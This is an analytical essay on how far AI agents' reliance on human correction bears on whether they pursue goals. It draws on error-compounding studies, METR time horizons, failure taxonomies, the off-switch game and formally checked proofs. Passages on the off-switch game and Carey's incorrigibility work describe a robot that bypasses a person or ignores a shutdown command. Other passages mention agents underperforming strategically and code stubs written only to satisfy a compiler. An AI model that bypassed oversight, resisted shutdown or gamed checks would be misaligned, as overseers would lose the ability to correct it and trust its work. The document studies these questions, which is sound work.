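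The decline in accuracy might have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, so length explained some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they also got worse as errors were added.

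So errors are not independent, at least for these models. This has little effect on the 37%, because that figure counts only flawless runs, and until its first error an agent has no errors in its history to react to. But the runs that fail will contain more errors. Suppose that an agent's error rate rises from 1% to 3% a step once it has made a mistake (the 3% is invented). A failed run of 100 steps will then contain 2.7 errors on average instead of 1.6. An early correction therefore helps more than it would if errors were independent, because it also prevents some later errors. A person who checks only at the end may have to correct several errors that all resulted from the first.

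The edited histories also work as a replay, because the experimenters reran the same turn after repairing what came before it and added no new facts about the task. Where the repair restored a model's accuracy, the model already had the ability to do that turn. Among the six causes of a correction, this is closest to ability left unused. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from training, since a model that has learned to predict the most likely next words may be more likely to produce a wrong sum after a conversation full of them. The sceptic has a point about these models, because they seem to have been partly continuing a pattern when they should have been adding.

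But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, may have weakened the tendency to continue the text. These models also work out each answer from scratch, and their written reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. In models that do not reason first, instructions to check their answers did not completely remove the effect, but deleting the earlier history reduced it.

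Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could do at once. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps at a success rate of at least 80%, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error in 9,800 steps. There is no reason to expect the same rate in a large codebase, where an agent has many possible actions and several plans may be correct. But Sinha and colleagues also found models reacting to their own errors in more realistic tests, including one where agents shop on a simulated website.

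### How METR computes a time horizon

Most real work does not divide into countable steps, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no good measurements. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

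The curve is logistic, and it can be written as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b × log₂(H / t),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon, and b says how quickly the odds worsen each time the task doubles in length. The 80% horizon is always shorter, since an agent can be more reliable only on easier tasks.

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.39. Going from 137 minutes to 25 takes about 2.45 halvings, so b is 1.39 / 2.45, or roughly 0.57. The curve predicts that GPT-5 will complete 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

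These numbers give another test of the assumption that each minute of human work carries the same independent risk of failure. Under that assumption, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 44 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is little more than half of that. The same assumption predicts a success rate of only 9% on eight-hour tasks. GPT-5 therefore did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant risk implies.

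The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Difficulty also rises unevenly with length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

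A time horizon expresses task length as the time people need, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon describes autonomous capability on one set of tasks and doesn't measure how much autonomy anyone has granted.

### A test that models have outgrown

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it cannot. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that were too hard for models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's hardest tasks took people about 30 hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the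 estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's *impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours made with the old tasks are unreliable.

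Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but testing on them is expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results on 20 November 2026, after METR had added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original estimate, in March 2025, was seven months.

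Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the week is a rough figure. The rate of growth is probably more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR's earlier analysis treats human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow.

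Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that no program can mark, and the models did worse on it. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, but its staff considered none of the designs good enough to use. The best, from Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, much as they were at judging proposals for safety research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) plausibly attributes this gap to reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

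Time horizons are a limited guide to how often people will have to step in, because METR measures them on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. Code can pass every test and still need correction by its user, like the stubs in the Bun project that satisfied the compiler.

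The gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work may be large. Faisal reports calculations that the author Ramez Naam made from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the horizon on real work at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart are roughly 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times higher. The exact multiples are unreliable because the two sets of figures are based on different tasks and different ways of judging success. But OpenAI has said that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

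### Being able to do a task and doing it every time

An agent that completes a task once and fails the next time has shown that it can do the task, but its user still has to check its work every time. It lacks what engineers call reliability. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) defines reliability for AI as the consistency of a system's performance over time and under varying conditions.

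A model may be able to solve many more long tasks than it can solve reliably. *I Underestimated AI Capabilities Again* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's old suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. It was inconsistent on ten tasks and may have lacked the ability to solve the other five.

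With six attempts per task, even these groups are uncertain. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time will fail all six attempts about a quarter of the time, so the model may be able to do some of the five tasks. And an agent that succeeds on all six could have a true success rate as low as about 61%, by the usual 95% standard, which would be poor for important work. Extending GPT-5's curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish such figures because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on details of the method.

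When an agent has an ability but doesn't always use it, the inconsistency is evidence of weak goal-directedness only if the failures go away when the agent is told to take more care. An agent can fail some of the time without trying any less, just as a basketball player who makes 70% of free throws tries equally hard on the other 30%.

Agents' reliability on the longest tasks may also be improving more slowly than their ability. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, pointed out that 50% horizons had jumped ahead of their earlier trend while 80% horizons had not, though the two had previously moved together. Some suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures. If the difference is real, agents are becoming able to attempt much longer tasks but still need someone to catch a large share of their failures, and the number of corrections could rise even as agents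 improve.

### What goes wrong in failed runs

Success rates do not show why a run failed, so researchers have to read the traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did. Cemri and colleagues did this for systems in which several agents divide up a job, and published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in 2025. In the first version of the study, expert annotators examined five such systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection has since grown to 1,642 traces from seven systems, with a language model doing the labelling.

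*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three groups that the 14 kinds of failure fall into. System design issues include not following the task's instructions and lacking rules about when to stop. Misalignment between agents covers breakdowns in coordination, such as one agent ignoring another. Task verification failures are missing or mistaken checks of the work.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to agents that carry out investigations and reports how common several of the failures were. For each failure, the table below adds the most likely of the six causes of a correction, and a rerun that could show that this cause is wrong.

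| Failure | Prevalence | Likeliest cause | Informative rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeys the task's instructions | 11.8% | Ability left unused, or missing ability | Repeat the instruction word for word |
| Approves faulty work | 9.1% | Missing ability | Allow more time for checking |
| Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Ability left unused | Remind the agent of the task |
| Does not ask about an ambiguity | 6.8% | Missing information | State the preference at the outset |
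| Stops before the task is complete | 6.2% | Ability left unused | Tell the agent to continue |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Missing information | Restore the lost record |

MAST's labels describe what an observer can see in a trace, so the same label can cover failures with different causes. A sceptic will notice three cases of a system not using an ability it has. Drifting off a task and stopping early are what we would expect from a system with a weak hold on its goal. But an agent may also stop early because it wrongly believes it has finished, which is a failure of verification, or because its designers never told it what counts as finished.

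None of the failures in the table corresponds to missing permission or a rule requiring human sign-off, because an agent that waits for approval has not failed. The table also omits deliberate underperformance, because it would look like one of the other failures. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents "failing incompetently", through unreliability, from agents that "fail competently" by strategically pursuing aims of their own.

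Whether an act counts as a failure can depend on whom the agent serves. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and hold private information. Some behaviour that counts as a failure under MAST can be faithful to one of these people and a failure for another. For example, an agent that withholds a fact from a colleague may be protecting its client. The paper also finds that three of MAST's failures, including conversation resets and repeated steps, do not arise when each agent keeps its own record. Those failures came from how people had built the systems, so they are poor evidence about the models' agency.

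Cemri and colleagues similarly concluded, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better underlying models will not be enough to remove all the failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organisation. Better models do seem to help, however. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, the model with the most accurate diagnoses, Gemini 3 Flash, also had consistently fewer failures. The same paper found that verification failures strongly predicted task failure. This fits the arithmetic, in which the outcome of a run depends less on how many errors the agent makes than on how many the check misses.

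### How fast the failures fell

The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects that people have paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for that model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%, and the previous Fable model, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%.

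Anyone who took the 97.5% failure rate of October 2025 as a sign that agents lack agency has to explain why the rate fell over the next 13 months. If they say that agents have since gained a good deal of agency, they must also say that Fable 5.2 has far more of it than Fable 5.1, a model of the same family that fails on 82% of the projects. They could instead hold that agents still have none, but then their view was never based on the failures.

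An ordinary improvement in accuracy or checking could have raised the success rate on freelance projects from 2.5% to 41.3%. If a project were a chain of 100 dependent steps, those success rates would correspond to accuracies of 96.4% and 99.1% per step. The rate of uncorrected errors would have to fall to about a quarter of what it was, and the same is true for chains of almost any length. An agent could achieve this by making fewer mistakes, or by making just as many and repairing three quarters of them before handing over the work. Freelance projects are not uniform chains, so the calculation shows only that this explanation is possible.

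Newer agents may also pursue their tasks more persistently. Reinforcement learning rewards success, and Sinha and colleagues thought it might be what stopped reasoning models from copying their own mistakes. The index cannot show whether persistence has increased, because it scores the finished project and does not record whether an agent that failed was unable to do the work, misunderstood the client or gave up. Fable 5.2 still fails on 58.7% of the projects, and those failures are no easier to interpret than the earlier ones.

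## Why capable agents still use outside checks

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early technical account of purpose, treats responsiveness to correction as a mark of having a goal. It calls behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final state. It then singles out behaviour steered by negative feedback, in which the gap between a system's present state and its goal serves as an error signal, and the system acts to shrink that gap. The essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

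By this account, a torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose of its own. A clock was built for a purpose but has none of its own, because its hands are not moving towards any final position.

The essay also allows that behaviour can be purposeful even if no signal guides it once it has begun. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly to correct its aim by sight. If it misses, its failure to adjust mid-strike is no evidence that it wasn't trying to catch the frog.

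A system can also miss its target even when its error signals are perfect. Suppose a machine starts 10 cm from its target and, at each step, moves towards it by k times the remaining distance. If k is 0.5, the error shrinks from 10 cm to 5 and then to 2.5. If k is 2.5, the machine overshoots by 15 cm, then by 22.5 cm in the other direction, and the error keeps growing. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with the effects of a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When a patient with this disease lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient obviously wants to drink, even though someone else needs to hold the glass.

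### Whether a person's instruction counts as feedback

A sceptic can object that the torpedo detects its own errors, while a coding agent often waits for someone to point its errors out. A remote-controlled boat crosses a pond only because a person watches and steers it. The purpose belongs to that person, and perhaps an agent's purpose likewise belongs to its user.

Comparing an agent to a boat is fair when a person dictates its every movement, but most corrections contain much less. In Tang and colleagues' study, a developer wanted numbered pages and got an endlessly scrolling one. By saying so, the developer told the agent what was wrong, but the agent would still have had to find the relevant code, choose a change and make it work, and a boat does nothing comparable.

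The agent also couldn't have learned of that error from any other source, because no compiler or test suite had a record of which kind of page the developer wanted. When the goal is to give a person what they want, that person's reaction is feedback from the world.

A mistaken correction would be a better test than a sound one of whether a system has a goal or is only being steered. The boat turns left whenever its operator signals left, even towards a rock. A system that treats instructions as evidence about its goal should act on most corrections but hesitate over one that clearly leads away from the goal. How much weight it should give a person's judgement depends on how reliable that judgement is, as a simple game illustrates.

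### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

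Suppose that the planned action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the robot can't tell which. If the person knows, and stops the action only when it is bad, the options have these expected values:

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

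Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the person prevents an expected loss of 4 (0.4 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person who always chooses correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

If a robot waits before acting, the person stops it 40% of the time. A robot that always acts at once is never corrected, but it achieves only a third as much toward the same goal. Judging the robots' goal-directedness by how rarely people stop them would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

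Real people make mistakes. Suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e.

This is more than the 2 from acting at once as long as e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot's action is bad. In general, if the action is worth V with probability p and −V otherwise, acting is worth (2p − 1)V and waiting is worth (p − e)V. A robot that leans towards acting should therefore wait whenever e is less than 1 − p, that is, whenever the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

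The robot's reason to wait therefore shrinks as it becomes more confident. At p = 0.99, it should wait only for a person who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also model a person who errs less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that this choice depends on only five statistics.

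Unequal stakes can give even a very confident agent a reason to wait. Suppose a coding agent is 99% sure a command will tidy a database, worth +1, but sees a 1% chance it will destroy the data, worth −1,000. Running the command is worth 0.99 − 10, or about −9. Asking a person first is worth 0.99 − 10.99e, where e is the person's error rate, so asking is better than doing nothing if e is below about 9%. The person can be worse than the agent at writing database commands as long as they are fairly good at recognising a dangerous one.

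In the basic game, waiting carries no penalty. If each interruption carried a penalty of 1, the robot in the first example should wait only when e is below 0.3, and asking about minor matters would hardly be worthwhile.

The game also helps answer the objection about instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that treats the person as just another part of its environment, like lightning that might hit the switch. If the person presses the switch half the time regardless of whether the action is good, waiting is worth 1 and acting is worth 2, so the robot does better to act. A person's decision is worth waiting for only because it depends on whether the action is good. The value of an error signal depends on how much it reveals about the goal, and very little on whether it comes from a sensor or a person.

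### When the robot is wrong about what people want

The result depends on the robot having the same goal as the person and being suitably uncertain about what that goal is. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives scenarios in which a mistake in the robot's model of what people value, such as a programming error, removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

With the numbers above, suppose that an error makes the robot 99% sure that its action is good, when the true probability is still 60%, and that the person errs 5% of the time. The robot values acting at 9.8 and waiting at 9.4, so it bypasses the person. The true values are 2 for acting and 5.5 for waiting. The person's judgement is much better than the robot's, but the robot cannot know this.

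Carey argues for studying systems that would obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly even when the rest of the robot's model is wrong. Such a system would be corrigible, a term *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses for systems that cooperate with their creators' attempts to correct them, despite any incentive to resist. ARCHES compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire them. That employee would receive few effective corrections and have plenty of agency.

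Accepting correction is not strong evidence that a system has a goal, because a built-in shutdown module would make it defer without any of the reasoning in the game. A system may defer because it has weighed the person's judgement against its own, because its developers trained it to obey, or because it lacks the permissions to do anything else. An experimenter could tell these apart by varying how reliable the person is. Unlike the robot in the game, a merely obedient one would keep deferring to someone who was usually wrong.

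### Asking for help as a skill

To benefit from a person's judgement, an agent has to recognise when it needs help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. In one example, someone asks a robot to put a bowl in the microwave, but there is more than one bowl and the wrong one could start a fire.

KnowNo uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to decide whether a robot should ask for help. The language model scores the possible actions, and the robot keeps those that score above a threshold. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks. To set the threshold, researchers take situations in which they know the right action and find the score that, say, 85% of the right actions exceed. The robot will then keep the right action in about 85% of similar new situations. To illustrate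 with made-up numbers, if the threshold were 0.2, the robot would ask if the model scored the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.40, but not if it scored them 0.93 and 0.05.

This method needs a short list of options and a set of solved examples that resemble the new task. Today's agents seldom have either, since they work for hours and often discover what they don't know only partway through. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on software and database tasks that each contain three to five blockers, which are pieces of missing information that the agent uncovers as it works. The agent has to ask a separate, targeted question to resolve each one.

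The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines the share of blockers that an agent's questions resolve with the share of its questions that are useful, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. If a task has four blockers and the agent asks four questions, three of which each resolve a different blocker, both shares are 75% and so is the score. If it asks ten questions to resolve the same three blockers, the score falls to about 43%.

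Training a model on this score improved its questions and raised the share of tasks it completed. This suggests that asking good questions is partly a separate skill that a model can lack even when it is good at the underlying work. A user who has to correct such a model is supplying information it should have asked for.

Two recent benchmarks suggest that agents still lack much of this skill. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that use a computer for simulated users, who often leave out some of what they want. On information-finding tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of the cases with missing details and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. The other models asked in no more than 5%. Across all models, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

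Asking did not reliably help either. Four models scored higher on attempts where they asked a question, and five scored lower. This may be partly because 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. Attempts with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the others. The comparison does not show that the bad answers caused the low scores, since agents also asked more often on harder tasks. But it fits the off-switch game's prediction that a question is worth little if the person answering it is often wrong.

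*EgoUseBench* (2026) shows how easily an agent can succeed without asking a question it needed to ask. Four models attempted 28 tasks in which the agent would normally need to ask which item the user meant. They ended with the right item in 78 of 112 attempts. In 69 of those successes, at least two items still fitted the request, given what the agent knew when it chose. The agent had received an answer that settled which item the user meant in only three of the successes.

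These agents guessed and happened to be right. Their users would have had nothing to correct, so counting corrections would make them look more autonomous than a careful agent that asked. This problem is separate from that of unreliable users, because here the agent never consults the user.

The timing of an agent's questions may matter, as well as whether it asks them at all. An early question can prevent mistakes in the many later steps that depend on the answer, but the agent may not yet know enough to ask it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that the usual benchmarks for long tasks do not vary the timing of clarification, so they can't show how much of an agent's trouble comes from asking too late.

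### How much mathematicians rely on one another

Capable people depend on outside checks too. The researchers who scored safety proposals for Baig and colleagues agreed no more often than they would have by chance until they discussed their scores. Mathematics is a harder test of this claim, because mathematicians work slowly and to a very high standard of proof.

The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem whose proof few people could check in full. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers, and the theorem gives a complete list of them. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.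 A mathematician who uses the theorem therefore mostly has to trust the specialists, who in turn have to trust each other.

In October 2026 Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, released a version of the whole proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of code. The agents received an initial blueprint that drew on 139 papers and books (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

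Translating the proof exposed mistakes in the published work. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions, but Axiom called 34 departures from the published record noteworthy, about one for every 440 pages.

The most substantial problem concerned the unbalanced group theorem, which the classification relies on. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on. The theorem and the classification are both true, but the theorem needed a new proof, which Axiom supplied.

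The mathematicians who wrote those 15,000 pages left errors that someone else had to find and repair, in one case 40 years later. They had the ability and a strong motive to check their own work, and often decades to do it. They were clearly still trying to classify the groups. Anyone who uses the argument from correction has to explain why similar evidence should count against an AI agent.

### Human guidance in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

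On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how accurately we can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. The proof is the most famous recent result in mathematics, and it involved both a human guide and extensive outside checking.

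Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had the pair try to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, then guided them to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contributions. An older argument by Stepanov proves a version of the hypothesis in which functions replace whole numbers. It relies on multiplicity, which roughly means that a function can be zero many times at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The pair drew on ideas from the simplified setting to imitate multiplicity with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so a sum of length a million would need a chain of a thousand.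 Alpöge calls this one of tens of such contributions.

How much the result depended on Alpöge is open to dispute. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone, because a gifted mathematician steered the work for months. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that the proof seems to have required its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises an earlier Quanta report that drew the same contrast with the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

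Alpöge's guidance limits what the proof can show about Claude's autonomous capability, but it has much less bearing on whether Claude was pursuing the proof. We wouldn't conclude that a doctoral student lacked purpose because they followed a supervisor's advice before overtaking the supervisor.

### How people checked 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. According to Torres, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee spending ten minutes on each page would need about 20 working years. Alpöge's short description of the argument did not convince specialists, and one told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

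Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. It cannot check whether the theorem is the one people care about. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But the code uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false.

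Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI had released with Lean code in October, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of a conjecture of Lech's, open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary from the same paper. Three of the papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error.

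The post sets out four questions to ask about any proof of this kind. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the proof, answers all of them:

- Is the formal statement the right one? It came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had already vetted it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
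- Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, assuming the standard axioms of set theory.

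The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs. The extra checkers are valuable because they are independent. Two checkers that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but still one in ten if they always miss the same errors.

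*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran the check using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a product built on Claude helped check a proof that Claude had helped find. This matters less because the verdict came from Lean's kernel and a second kernel written by other people, not from Claude. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the check.

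The statement is the least certain part of the formalized classification of finite simple groups. The computer has checked the proof, but people still have to check that it proves the theorem they meant. Buzzard estimates that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them outside Mathlib and all in a library that AI wrote. As of November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases that belong to none of the infinite families. He thinks by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, since a wrong list of groups would probably have been impossible to prove complete.

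### Who sets the goal, finds the errors and repairs them

A person who corrects an agent may be doing up to three jobs: setting the goal, detecting an error and repairing it. The cases so far divide these jobs quite differently.

| Case | Sets the goal | Detects errors | Repairs errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled boat | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Homing torpedo | Crew | Torpedo | Torpedo |
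| Stubs in the Bun project | Sumner | Sumner, then the reviewing copies of Claude | Claude |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Lean, for invalid steps; Alpöge and Claude, for the approach | Alpöge and Claude |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Axiom's staff | Lean, the agents and Axiom's staff | The agents, under the staff's direction |

None of the machines in the table chose its own final goal, not even the torpedo, which Rosenblueth and colleagues describe as intrinsically purposeful. If purpose requires choosing one's own final goal, then even a flawless agent that carries out a user's request has no purpose, and corrections are irrelevant to whether an agent has one.

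Dependence on others to detect errors is also weak evidence, as the mathematicians' mistakes show. Dependence on others to repair them is more informative. When the person only points out an error and the agent works out the fix, the agent uses the report as the torpedo uses the signal from its target. When the person also has to write the fix, the agent may have lacked the ability to do so or may not have used it. To distinguish these cases, a log would need to include what the person supplied (a new goal, a report of an error or a finished repair) and what the agent then did with it.

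## Measuring pursuit of a goal separately from ability

A clumsy agent that tries its hardest will often need more corrections than a skilled one that cuts corners, so the number of corrections does not show which is pursuing its goal harder. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) proposed a score that compares each agent's performance with the best its own abilities allow, instead of with a perfect result.

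### Scoring an agent against its own best

The score uses three average returns, which measure how well the task turns out: the return the agent actually achieves, the return it would achieve by choosing actions at random, and the return it would achieve by fully using its abilities.

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-ability return − random return)

An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A negative score means the agent did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what it could do.

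Suppose that two agents each have to build the tallest tower they can from two blocks, and that picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. A strong agent could reach 18 cm but builds 16.5. A weak agent could reach only 16 cm, and builds 16. Their scores are

strong agent: (16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.5

weak agent: (16 − 15) / (16 − 15) = 1

If the user needs an 18 cm tower, the weak agent's tower is 2 cm short and the strong agent's is 1.5 cm short. The weak agent needs more correction, but it is more goal-directed. Telling the strong agent to measure the blocks again might be enough, but the weak agent has already done all it can, so somebody will have to choose the blocks for it.

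### The block-stacking experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested models in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. The models typed commands to measure, lift and stack the blocks. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers told the models that repeated measurements would help and that there was no limit on them.

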